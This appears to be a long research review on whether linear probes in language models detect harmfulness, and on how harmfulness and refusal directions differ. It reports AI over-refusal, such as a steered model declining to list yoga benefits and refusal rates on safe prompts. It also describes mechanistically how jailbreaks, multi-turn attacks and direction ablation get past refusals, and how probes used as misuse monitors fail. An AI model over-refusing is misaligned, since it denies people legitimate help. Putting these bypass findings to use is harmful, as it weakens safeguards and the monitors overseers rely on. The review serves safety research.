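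The four groups came from the ratings, not the scans. The scans showed a different pattern of activity for each group, and the temporoparietal junction responded to all four. Grouping by ratings puts things that happen in the same scenes together, even if every viewer can tell them apart. A war film, for example, may well show both cruelty and betrayal. A training set for a harmfulness probe could easily have the same overlap. If most of its harmful examples are also dishonest, degrading or illegal, the direction the probe finds may be closer to vice than to harm.

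### How far the concept stretches

People who agree that harm is what matters may still disagree about how much the word covers. Nick Haslam uses "concept creep" to mean the gradual widening of psychological concepts related to harm, such as bullying, trauma and prejudice. These concepts can spread to new kinds of cases, as when "bullying" came to include bullying in offices and online as well as in schoolyards, or to milder cases, as when "trauma" came to include hearing about someone else's terrible experience.

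*Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* summarises the historical evidence. In Google's digitised books, language about harm rose steeply from around 1980, while language about the other moral foundations did not. In about 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2018, words such as "harassment" and "trauma" became more frequent and some concepts broadened. "Addiction", for example, became less closely associated with substances and more with activities like gaming. These shifts in meaning are better evidence that what people count as harm has changed, because a rise in frequency alone would only show that people talk about harm more.

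A probe trained on older labels might need only a lower threshold to detect the milder cases that downward creep adds. But its direction may not capture what the new kinds of cases added by outward creep have in common.

People living at the same time also differ in what they count as harm. McGrath and Haslam (2020), in *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, wrote short stories about borderline cases and asked people how far they agreed that each was an example of bullying, mental disorder, prejudice or trauma. In one of the trauma stories, a 15-year-old struggles to make friends after his family moves to another state. In a story from the set as a whole, a woman's colleagues sometimes still play pranks on her after she has asked them to stop. The researchers kept ten stories for each concept and tested the scale on two samples of American online workers (350 and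 301 people) and on 341 students at an Australian university, most of them in their teens or early twenties.

People with a broad concept of one of these harms tended to have broad concepts of the others, but the correlations between the four concepts were only 0.23 to 0.50 across the three samples. The scale as a whole still had an internal consistency of 0.89 in the first sample, where 1 is the maximum. Any two of its 40 ratings correlated at only about 0.17, but the formula for averages in the previous section gives 0.89 when r = 0.17 and k = 40. Adding up enough loosely related judgements can therefore produce a dependable score even if they don't all measure one thing. Similarly, a dependable direction fitted to many kinds of harm may not represent a single concept.

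Politics and moral outlook accounted for part of the difference between people. In the second American sample, people with broader concepts of harm tended to have a stronger concern for care (a correlation of 0.44) and more liberal views (0.40), but breadth was unrelated to concern for loyalty, authority or purity. Among the Australian students, the correlation with liberal views was only 0.16. Women had slightly broader concepts than men in both groups. McGrath and Haslam had also expected older people to have narrower concepts, because they learned the words before their meanings broadened, but found no significant relation with age. This counts somewhat against the idea that people keep the meanings they learned when young, although older people who do small paid jobs online may not be typical of their age group.

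A general readiness to say "yes" doesn't explain why some people have broader concepts of harm either. The researchers also asked participants questions such as whether chess is a sport or yeast is an animal. People who said "yes" to more of these had somewhat broader concepts of harm in the American sample, but slightly narrower ones in the Australian sample.

### When raters judge AI outputs

Developers usually ask raters a broader question than whether something is bullying. DICES, a dataset built to study disagreement about chatbot safety, contains 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into saying something unsafe. According to *SimBench* (2025), 173 raters from the United States and India judged the last reply in each conversation, and each question received about 72 answers on average. One question was whether the reply was unsafe for any reason, including violence,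 bad advice, stereotypes and conspiracy theories. Two raters could therefore both answer "yes" for unrelated reasons. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, note that the raters disagreed substantially and that demographic factors predicted some of the disagreement.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, measured such differences for AI-generated images. They recruited 637 raters in 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity, and had at least 20 of them judge each of 1,000 images together with its prompt. Agreement between raters was 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance produces. The researchers had picked images that divided earlier raters, so agreement on ordinary material is probably higher.

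Group membership had a small effect on harm scores. The probability that a randomly chosen Black rater would give a higher score than a randomly chosen White rater was 0.57, and the probability for women compared with men was 0.55. A probability of 0.5 would mean no difference, so most of the disagreement must lie within groups. Raters also gave lower scores when asked how harmful they found an image themselves than when asked how harmful others would find it, and the groups differed less when asked about others. If an instruction only asks whether something is harmful, raters have to choose which of these two questions to answer.

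Experts don't necessarily agree more than the public does. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. After practising together for 90 minutes with a detailed scoring guide, the psychiatrists rated eight qualities, from empathy to the likelihood of harm, on the same five-point scale. Even so, only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses, and the rest came from disagreement and error. For the severity of potential harm, the figure was 19%. None of the eight qualities reached the 40% that researchers commonly treat as the minimum for fair reliability.

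These percentages overstate how much the psychiatrists disagreed. Such a measure is low when raters disagree, but also when the responses are all much alike. A typical rating was only about half a point from the three psychiatrists' average. They disagreed more about responses that might encourage hallucinations, suicide or self-harm than about responses on attention-deficit disorder, but disagreement was just 0.14 points greater for suicide than for attention-deficit disorder. Three raters are also too few to show how common each of their outlooks is among psychiatrists.

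Experts A and C differed sharply on one of the eight qualities, whether a response made the limits of a chatbot clear. C gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2. A never scored that low, and on 163 of the 170 occasions when A gave a 4, C gave a 2. Interviews afterwards showed that they used different criteria, so they could score a response differently even if they agreed on every fact about it. C gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if it didn't claim to be providing therapy and suggested seeing a professional.

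### What an average label measures

Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings yields a standard that none of the experts holds. If A rates a response 4 and C rates it 2, the average is 3, which would satisfy neither. As with chess and hiking in the previous section, adding raters would only make the estimate of this compromise more precise. For example, by the formula for averages, a reliability of 0.27 for one psychiatrist would rise to 0.90 for the average of 25.

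An average can also favour one person's concept over another's without anyone intending it. C gave 332 responses the same score, so A and B alone determine how those responses rank against one another. A direction depends on differences between examples, so one fitted to the averages would mostly reflect A's and B's standards, and C's would show up only through the remaining 28 responses. Raters who use more of the scale have more influence on the direction, whether or not their judgement is better.

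Labels for clear cases are much safer to rely on, since people across cultures condemn murder and abuse. For other cases, researchers could fit a separate direction to each rater's labels and measure the angles between these directions. If there were enough labels to limit noise, a wide angle would suggest that two raters use different criteria, as A and C did, and not just different thresholds.

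## What probes for harmfulness find

Measuring the angles between directions can also show whether different kinds of harm share one direction. Shah and colleagues did this with their 55 probes in Llama 3.1 8B, one for each kind of harm. They trained each probe to distinguish ten harmful prompts from ten in Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The probes read every token, so the labels marked each word of a harmful prompt as harmful, including "the". The probes read the output of each layer's attention step, which moves information between tokens, instead of the residual stream, because this worked slightly better.

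Every probe had at least 84% accuracy on held-out data at every layer. The held-out tenth of twenty prompts is only two prompts, which can't produce a score of 84%, so accuracy must have been measured over tokens. If tokens from the same prompt were in both the training and test data, the test was easier than it looks, because each token's activation also carries information about the words before it.

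### The arithmetic of effective rank

To find out how many dimensions the 55 directions occupy, Shah and colleagues used singular value decomposition. This method finds the single direction that accounts for as much as possible of the total squared length of a set of vectors, then the best direction perpendicular to it, and so on. If σ₁, σ₂, … are the resulting singular values in descending order, the first m directions account for a share

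(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²)

The effective rank is the smallest m for which this share reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 95%, Shah and colleagues got an effective rank of 1 at every layer except the second-to-last one.

A simple case shows how similar the probes must be to produce this result. Take k vectors of length 1, and suppose every pair has cosine similarity c. The table of their dot products has 1 on the diagonal and c everywhere else. Its eigenvalues are the squared singular values. One of them is 1 + (k − 1)c, and the other k − 1 are all 1 − c. They add up to k, so the first direction accounts for

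(1 + (k − 1)c) / k

For 55 perpendicular vectors this is 1/55, or 1.8%. To reach 95%, c has to be (0.95 × 55 − 1)/54 ≈ 0.95, which is an angle of about 18 degrees. Unrelated directions in the 4,096 dimensions of this model would be close to 90 degrees apart, so the probes really are alike. (The calculation assumes equal lengths. Shah and colleagues used the raw weights, so a few unusually long vectors could have raised the share.)

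Probes can still differ when the rank is 1. In the equal-cosine case, each probe's vector is the sum of a shared part of length √c and a part of its own of length √(1 − c). At c = 0.95, the probe's own part is 22% of the vector's length, and it could contain whatever distinguishes an employment scam from a weapon. To test this, Shah and colleagues clustered the 55 vectors and compared the clusters with the broader categories people had put the harms in. Agreement averaged 0.0003 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and never rose above 0.072. The differences between the probes therefore don't follow the human categories, and with only ten prompts per kind of harm, they may be mostly noise.

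People's judgements of harm are much less uniform than this. In McGrath and Haslam's questionnaire, the ratings of two items typically correlated at about 0.17. With 40 items, the same formula gives a first component that explains only 19% of the variance. The size of the gap is a reason to ask whether the probes have something in common besides harm, although a correlation between ratings isn't the same as an angle between probes.

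### What else the probes have in common

One possible explanation is that the probes shared harmless prompts. Shah and colleagues' description implies that all 55 probes used the same ten, and they don't report a run with a separate set for each probe.

The effect is easiest to calculate for differences in means. Let hₖ be the average activation for harm k and s the average for the harmless prompts, both measured from some common centre, so that each direction is hₖ − s. Now suppose that the kinds of harm have nothing to do with one another, so that all the hₖ are perpendicular to each other and to s. If each hₖ has length a and s has length b, the cosine between any two directions is

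b² / (a² + b²)

When a = b, the cosine is 0.5 and the first component accounts for 51% of the total. Reusing the harmless prompts can thus make unrelated directions look similar. But it would produce a cosine of 0.95 only if b were more than four times a, and chance features of ten prompts alone seem unlikely to make b that large.

The harmful prompts also come from a single dataset. If they share a style, that style adds to the common part of every direction, and b becomes the whole gap between the harmful dataset and Alpaca. That gap could plausibly be four times as large as the typical difference between two kinds of harm. Some of it would reflect harm, and some would reflect length, tone or phrasing. Giving each probe its own ten Alpaca prompts would remove the effect of using one small sample but leave the difference in style. A better control would be to train 55 probes to separate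 the same Alpaca prompts from prompts on harmless topics, such as gardening or chess, written in the style of the harmful ones. If those probes were also 18 degrees apart, the similarity would have little to do with harm.

Larger samples give less uniform results. The study of Olmo 3 7B described in the first section used 1,000 prompts for each of seven kinds of harm, again with Alpaca prompts as the harmless examples. The directions for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime, and drugs and weapons were close together. The direction for privacy violations stayed far from them throughout training, and those for hate speech and discrimination were in between. This looks more like several related concepts than one. But some of this arrangement existed before training began, when the network couldn't have learned anything about privacy or violence, so shared vocabulary must account for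 part of it.

### Why a few examples are easy to separate

A straight line can separate any three points in a plane that don't lie on one line, however we label them. The same holds for more points in higher dimensions, because a probe with d weights and a constant has d + 1 adjustable numbers, and each training example imposes one condition on them. If there are no more examples than adjustable numbers, and the examples are in general position, some setting meets every condition exactly. A probe can therefore perfectly separate twenty prompts in 4,096 dimensions even if coin tosses decide the labels. Treating each token as an example changes little, since twenty short prompts contain a few hundred tokens.

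This makes accuracy on the training examples useless as evidence. Accuracy on held-out examples is better evidence, because a probe fitted to coin-toss labels can't predict new ones better than chance. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a second probe on what was left. The second probes averaged about 87% accuracy on held-out data, compared with 90% for the first. Spare dimensions alone can't explain that, so the activations must distinguish harmful prompts from Alpaca prompts along more than one direction.

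Shah and colleagues suggest that each kind of harm may have a nonlinear representation. A simpler explanation is redundancy, since the two sets of prompts differ in topic, vocabulary and phrasing, and a probe can use any of these. Ablating a probe's direction also removes only part of the difference between the two averages, unless the probe points exactly along that difference. If the cosine between the probe and the difference is 0.6, as for two of the directions in the toy model, 80% of the difference remains. The second set of probes was also less uniform than the first. No single direction accounted for 95% of the total at any layer, although one accounted for 84% at every layer, which corresponds to angles of about 33 degrees.

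Held-out accuracy can be high even when the network has learned very little, as it was for the nearly random Olmo network. An untrained network still gives different words different activations, so a weighted sum of activations can work as a weighted count of words. If harmful prompts contain "steal" and "bomb" and Alpaca prompts contain "summarise" and "recipe", that count is enough to separate them.

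### What Shah's probes respond to

Shah and colleagues tested their probes on unfamiliar data, a mix of 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection and 100 school maths problems. They counted a prompt as harmful if any of the 55 probes flagged it. Average accuracy fell to 65% on this test, even though distinguishing requests about weapons from arithmetic problems shouldn't require a concept of harm. At most layers, the maths problems were correctly classified as harmless, but at the early and late layers, many of the harmful requests were too.

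On 300 prompts from a dataset of toxic and non-toxic text, the probe for weapons at layer 16 gave some of its highest scores to "Talal", "the", "Halifax" and "Fairfield", and "terrorism" came tenth. The probe for data theft at layer 19 shared nine of its top ten words with the weapons probe. We'd expect this overlap from nearly parallel probes, but the shared words plainly don't have harm in common. The probes also misfired on innocent sentences, scoring "weapon" at 0.92 in a sentence about a chef sharpening "cooking weapons" and "threat" at 0.85 in a weather report. Some results were better. In a passage written to contain several kinds of harm, the employment-scam probe responded most to phrases about collecting sensitive information.

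If the model relied on these directions to recognise harmful requests, removing them should have made it less safe. Shah and colleagues removed all 55 directions and gave the model 100 harmful prompts. The share of safe responses rose from 89% to 91%, and removing only the main direction also gave 91%. A change of two prompts in a hundred could easily be chance. After the removal, the model may have relied on the information that the second set of probes detected, as Shah and colleagues suggest, or it may never have used these directions.

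Steering along the main direction had a much larger effect and raised the share of safe responses to 100% at the best setting. This result is hard to interpret, partly because singular value decomposition doesn't determine which way a direction points. The steering formula subtracts the direction, but without a check on its sign, subtracting it could make the model represent a request as less harmful, or as more harmful and so more likely to be refused. The effect also varied between models. Against an automated attack that rewrites a prompt until the model complies, steering cut the success rate from 94% to 50% in Llama but left it at 100% in Qwen 2 7B.

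### New wording and new datasets

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger drop in accuracy on unfamiliar data than Shah and colleagues found. Wang, Wei and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful datasets, using seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was nearly always above 99% on new prompts from the same sources, but ranged from 0 to 43% on two unfamiliar harmful datasets, HarmBench and AdvBench.

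Three further experiments suggest that the probes had learned how harmful prompts tend to be phrased. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases scored between 84 and 100% on the familiar data. Probes flagged 40 to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words. In the third experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o turn harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same structure, such as "How to make a bread" for "How to make a bomb". The probes classified only 8 to 37% of these correctly. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions so that they no longer resembled the originals, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100%.

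The models themselves did much better. When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, three of them answered correctly for 96 to 100% of the prompts in each of four datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench. So a probe's failure doesn't show that a model has no usable concept of harm.

Wang and colleagues' lowest figures also make the failure look worse than it is. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is the share that the probe flagged. A probe could rank every harmful prompt above every harmless one and still have zero accuracy if its threshold were too high for the new data. AUC avoids this problem by measuring the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

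In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested probes for malicious prompts, a category that includes harmful requests, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and instructions hidden in emails or web pages to hijack an AI agent. Fomin collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, then repeatedly trained a probe on 17 of them and tested it on the one left out. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when they didn't. For three other models, it fell from above 0.99 to between 0.83 and 0.92. The Llama probe is still useful on an unfamiliar dataset, but it ranks a benign prompt above a malicious one in about 9% of pairs, compared with 0.4% on familiar data.

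More varied training data seems to help, though more on some benchmarks than others. In Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues' probes caught 15% or 42% of AdvBench, depending on which harmful dataset they were trained on, while Fomin's caught 91%. On HarmBench, Wang and colleagues' probes caught 8% or 29%, and Fomin's caught 43%.

To look for the cause of the drop, Fomin trained a second set of probes, which correctly identified the dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time. Most of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so knowing the dataset was often enough to know the label. Removing the top 16 directions that identify datasets lowered accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 points on average instead of raising it, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The signals for where a prompt came from and whether it is malicious partly overlap. The film ratings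 in the previous section presented the same difficulty, because cruelty and betrayal occurred in the same scenes.

A probe's results also depend on where it reads the model's activations. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) computed a separate malicious direction for each source of attacks. In Google's Gemma 4 12B, these directions had little in common, with an average cosine of 0.18. When David and Fomin added a sentence after the user's message asking the model to classify the message, and read the activation at the end of that sentence, the average cosine rose to 0.90. A direction computed without one source then separated that source's prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.93, up from 0.74.

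The added sentence didn't need to mention malice to improve the ranking, so the improvement is weaker evidence than it seems for a shared direction that appears once the model has to make a judgement. Asking the model to sort messages into "A" and "B", with no explanation of either, helped about as much. In Gemma, even an irrelevant fact about the ocean aligned the directions well enough to raise the AUC to about 0.93. The improvement may simply come from reading every prompt at the same final word. Without any added sentence, the directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 9B already transferred to unseen sources with AUCs of 0.93 and 0.96. These are among the best results for a single direction, although each test used one shared pool of harmless prompts, so mainly the attacks were new.

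### Probes built for deployment

Companies that use probes to catch misuse have improved them by narrowing the target and changing the design. Kramár and colleagues, working on Gemini, consider only cyberattacks. Their examples include "hard negatives", harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how hackers breached the credit agency Equifax in 2017. A probe that detected only the topic of hacking would wrongly flag these questions. The table compares the simplest linear probe, which averages over all tokens, with the design they selected and with Gemini 2.5 Flash given the prompt as text.

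| | Averaged linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 11% | 7% | 14% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts mostly because it averages over the whole prompt. These prompts contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code, so a harmful request of 100 tokens contributes a few ten-thousandths of the average. The selected probe scores each stretch of ten tokens separately and takes the highest score. It detects attacks in long prompts even though Kramár and colleagues trained it only on shorter ones. However, it missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories.

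*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The researchers split long sessions with an AI agent into passages, had a language model label each one according to a written policy on cyber misuse, and trained the probe on over a million labelled passages. The probe keeps a running summary of each session. In new sessions, it caught 93% of harmful passages and flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions. On short requests from a separate benchmark, it caught 79% of the harmful ones and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones. This drop is much smaller than the one Wang and colleagues found. In 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another outside source, the probe raised a false alarm in only 0.56%.

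These results show that activations contain enough information to detect at least one kind of harm in varied settings. They are weaker evidence for a single harmfulness direction, because most of the successful probes don't use one. According to Alfano and colleagues, Anthropic's published design takes a linear score at each token and smooths it over time, but the Google, OpenAI and Reflection AI designs first pass each activation through a small neural network. That network can combine several directions or use a curved boundary. The probes' target is also narrower than harm in general. A written policy on hacking settles many questions on which annotators would otherwise disagree, so a probe trained on it only has to learn the policy.

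### Controls for topic and style

Matched pairs are the most direct way to test whether a probe detects harm, because a harmful prompt and its harmless twin can share their phrasing and most of their words. The probes did badly on Wang and colleagues' bomb and bread prompts, which are matched pairs, but that result also depends on the threshold. Suppose Alpaca prompts score around 0, the harmless twins around 3 and the harmful originals around 5. A probe trained on Alpaca and the originals would put its threshold near 2.5 and flag every twin, even though it detects harm as well as phrasing and ranks every original above every twin.

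The Olmo study used the same pairs but measured ranking instead. Ranking was close to chance in the untrained network and improved during training. I think this is the best evidence that a simple harmfulness direction comes to reflect more than style, because the study used both matched pairs and an untrained baseline. When the harmless twins were also rephrased, directions from early in training again separated them from the originals, this time presumably by sentence structure. A pair is therefore a useful control only if both members are equally natural and similarly phrased.

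Holding out whole categories tests whether the model represents harm as a single concept. A researcher could train a probe on all but one of Shah and colleagues' 55 categories of harm and test it on the last, pairing each harmful prompt with a closely matched harmless one. A probe that detects a general concept of harm should rank the harmful prompt higher in each held-out pair, while one that detects a collection of topics should do no better than chance. The same test on an untrained network would show how much of the result comes from vocabulary.

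A probe that had learned only which nouns are dangerous would rank "bomb" and "bread" correctly, so a correct ranking doesn't show that the probe detects harmfulness. A harder test uses pairs that keep the object and change the purpose, such as asking how to open "my locked car" and "my neighbour's locked car". The words "my" and "my neighbour's" are harmless on their own, so a probe has to use information about how they combine with the rest of the request.

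## Judging a request harmful and refusing it

A probe that ranks "my neighbour's locked car" above "my locked car" may still not be detecting harm, because a chat model is also more likely to refuse the first request. If a model refuses every request it classes as harmful and answers all the others, a probe for upcoming refusals gets the same results as a probe for harmfulness. People easily distinguish judging a request harmful from refusing it. A pharmacist may think a question about overdoses is dangerous but answer it because a worried parent is asking, or may decline a harmless question because it is about tax.

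### One direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They did this at every layer and at each token of the fixed text that separates the request from the model's reply. From these candidate directions, they kept the one that had the most effect on refusals and the least on other behaviour. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

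People understandably took this for a harmfulness direction, since the two sets of requests differ in harmfulness and the steered model talks about harm. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) call it "the extracted harmfulness direction" at one point in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. Arditi and colleagues were more careful, naming the direction after its effect and writing that it might represent "harm", "danger" or nothing that is easy to describe. The yoga reply doesn't settle what the direction represents, since a model that has learned to justify refusals by citing danger may do so whether or not it represents yoga as harmful.

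Comparing the two sets of requests couldn't settle it either. Suppose an activation gains vector a when the request is harmful and vector b when the model is about to refuse.

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | a + b | a |
| Harmless request | b | 0 |

Chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests and answer nearly all plainly harmless ones, so the difference in means compares the top left cell with the bottom right one and gives a + b. If a and b are perpendicular and equally long, this sum has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them and could be mistaken for either. Separating a from b requires the other two cells, where the model answers harmful requests or refuses harmless ones.

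There was already a hint that a model might represent harmfulness separately from refusal. In one small model, Arditi and colleagues found that a string of text designed to defeat refusals lowered activity along the refusal direction to the level seen with harmless requests. They noted a 2023 finding by Andy Zou and colleagues that such strings barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness.

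### Harmfulness at one token, refusal at another

Zhao and colleagues collected the two missing kinds of example, harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless requests that it had refused. They then checked whether the activations for each kind were more like those for refused harmful requests or those for answered harmless ones. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the template, just before the reply begins. They chose these positions because a model may stop refusing a request when the template's closing tokens are missing, which suggests that refusal forms at those tokens.

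Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful (the rows of the table above). Harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to other harmless ones. At the last token of the template, activations clustered by whether the model answered or refused (the columns), so answered harmful requests lay closer to other answered requests. A difference in means taken at the last token of the request is therefore unlikely to be only a refusal direction. It could still reflect the shared phrasing discussed in the previous section, because answered and refused harmful requests may have similar wording.

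The harmfulness signal also hardly changed when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests. They therefore built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by the group its activation falls into. Using Qwen 2's activations, it correctly classified 75% of harmful requests rewritten to be persuasive, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained for this kind of task.

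### The reply inversion test

Grouping shows what the activations contain, but not what the model does with them. Steering along either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering doesn't distinguish them. The question about harm described in the first section, which Zhao and colleagues call the reply inversion task, can distinguish them because the model has to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Their slides give these examples.

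| User wants to | No steering | Steering along harmfulness | Steering along refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

They conclude that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction triggers words that express refusal.

The first half of this conclusion is well supported. The same direction makes the model refuse a plain request and answer "Certainly" to the question about harm. A direction that merely favoured negative or affirmative words couldn't do both. Both results make sense if the direction leads the model to treat the request as harmful.

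The second half is weaker, as an objection from a reader of the study shows. The researchers' "refusal rate" for this task is the share of replies that say "No", but "No" here is an answer meaning that the request is harmless, not a refusal. In the bomb example, steering along the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". The direction seems to push the model towards "No" whatever the request, so the unchanged "No" for the cake doesn't show that the model's judgement of the cake was unaffected. A better test would use neutral answers such as "1" and "2" and swap their meanings in half of the trials, so that a preference for one answer would cancel out.

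### Perpendicular but connected

Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of only around 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2. This figure is hard to interpret alone because the directions come from different tokens, and even a single concept might have different directions at different tokens.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a partial control for this. They computed both directions in Llama 3.1 8B from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, changing only the token. They then computed a second pair from the first 32 tokens of the model's replies. At layer 27, the two harmfulness directions resembled each other and so did the two refusal directions, but harmfulness and refusal were nearly perpendicular. A change of token alone wouldn't produce that pattern. At layer 12, however, all four directions lay close to one line, so a researcher who looked only there would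 conclude that the model had one concept.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared directions at a single token, but used moral judgement in place of harmfulness. One direction separated upcoming refusals from upcoming compliance, and the other separated upcoming disapproval from upcoming approval in moral questions. The cosine between them was 0.10 in Olmo 3 7B, 0.08 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.32 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The two low figures fit unrelated directions just as well as they fit Reblitz-Richardson's interpretation, active separation. Activations at this token vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, and in 15 dimensions about 30% of random pairs have a cosine within 0.10 of zero.

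One direction can causally affect another that is perpendicular to it, because a layer can read its input from the first and write its output along the second. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports this kind of arrangement in a multilingual model. The model detects harm in its middle layers, in much the same way for every language. The change in activation that accompanies a refusal has a cosine of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at every layer, and its length grows from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18.

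To test for a causal link in Olmo, Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of the activation between 42 pairs of matched requests and measured how much of the difference in the model's response this transferred. The copied parts came from a three-dimensional "moral subspace" that separates moral from neutral text. Copying more of this subspace increased the effect on moral judgements, but the effect on refusal levelled off once the copied part contained a single direction for harm. About three quarters of what drives refusal lay outside the subspace. So in Olmo, harm contributes to refusal, but the model's broader moral distinctions mostly don't. Reblitz-Richardson ran the full experiment only on Olmo, and a simpler check suggests that Llama's refusals do depend on broader moral content.

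### When the two come apart

Jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's refusals, are the most natural source of harmful requests that a model answers. If harmfulness and refusal are separate, a jailbreak could work by suppressing either one. Chua and colleagues measured both in Llama 3.1 8B for three kinds of successful jailbreak. Jailbreaks that gave the model a persona left the harmfulness signal high and the refusal signal low, as Zhao and colleagues had found for some jailbreaks. Jailbreaks disguised as computer code left both signals low. Jailbreaks that rewrote the request left harmfulness low and refusal high, yet the model complied, which counts against the idea that the refusal direction decides whether a model refuses.

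While the model wrote its replies to the persona and rewriting attacks, both signals rose to the level of ordinary harmful replies. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it produces it. Their own geometry suggests a more modest interpretation. Let H, R and B be the average activations of harmful, refusing and benign replies. The reply-side harmfulness direction is H − B and the refusal direction is R − H. If these are perpendicular, then

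(H − B) · (R − H) = 0, so (H − B) · R = (H − B) · H

This means refusals and harmful replies get the same average score for harmfulness. If a direction scores instructions for a weapon no higher than a refusal to provide them, it may be tracking the subject of the conversation. Producing harmful text may also be a separate ability from recognising it, as the next section discusses.

The gap between the two signals also appears when an attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) used three automated methods to generate such conversations from 100 harmful goals and 100 harmless goals matched by topic. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, harmful and harmless conversations became easier to separate along a harmfulness direction as the conversations went on. That direction had low cosine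 similarity to a second direction, computed by comparing successful attacks with failed ones.

Husieva and Alvarez infer from this that multi-turn attacks don't work by hiding harm from the model. The evidence is suggestive, but they made no interventions, and they acknowledge that later messages may just be more explicit. Their second direction is also an imperfect proxy for refusal, because an attack can fail without a refusal if the model gives a vague or useless answer.

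### Training the two to move together

If some attacks succeed because a model represents harm but doesn't refuse, training could tie the two signals together. This is the aim of HARC, the fine-tuning method that Chua and colleagues propose. Let p_harm be the cosine between the activation and the harmfulness direction at the last token of the request, and p_ref the cosine with the refusal direction at a template token after it. Training reduces these penalties:

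harmful prompt: max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

harmless prompt: max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

Here m is a target level. If m is 0.5, a harmful prompt with p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1 has a penalty of 0.4, all of it for the weak refusal signal. Training links the two directions by raising both signals on some prompts and lowering both on others, although no term links them directly. Similar penalties apply during the reply, to catch attacks that disguise harmful requests.

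Chua and colleagues compared the result with the original models and with models they had simply trained to refuse on the same data.

| | Successful attacks, average of four kinds | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Trained to refuse | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Trained to refuse | 25.7% | 33.9% |
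| HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% |

HARC made both models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, whereas ordinary refusal training made them more cautious about everything. This suggests that the two directions pick out something useful. But HARC also includes a term, absent from ordinary refusal training, that keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones, and this may explain some of the drop in wrong refusals. The gains were smallest for attacks disguised as code, as the theory predicts, because these attacks leave neither signal for training to strengthen. Their success rate in Llama fell only from 35% to 29%.

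After training, the cosine between the two directions rose in the layers that HARC had targeted. This may make the model harder to monitor. Latent Guard can catch a wrong refusal because its harmfulness reading may differ from the model's behaviour, and such differences become rarer as training links the two signals more closely.

### Is refusal itself one thing?

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages, the difference-in-means method. Pushing further along a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to end refusals of harmful requests without changing answers to harmless ones. Directions found this way had fewer side effects. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 normally, 52.8 with the difference-in-means direction removed and 56.7 with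 the optimised one removed. The difference-in-means direction therefore seems to contain more than refusal.

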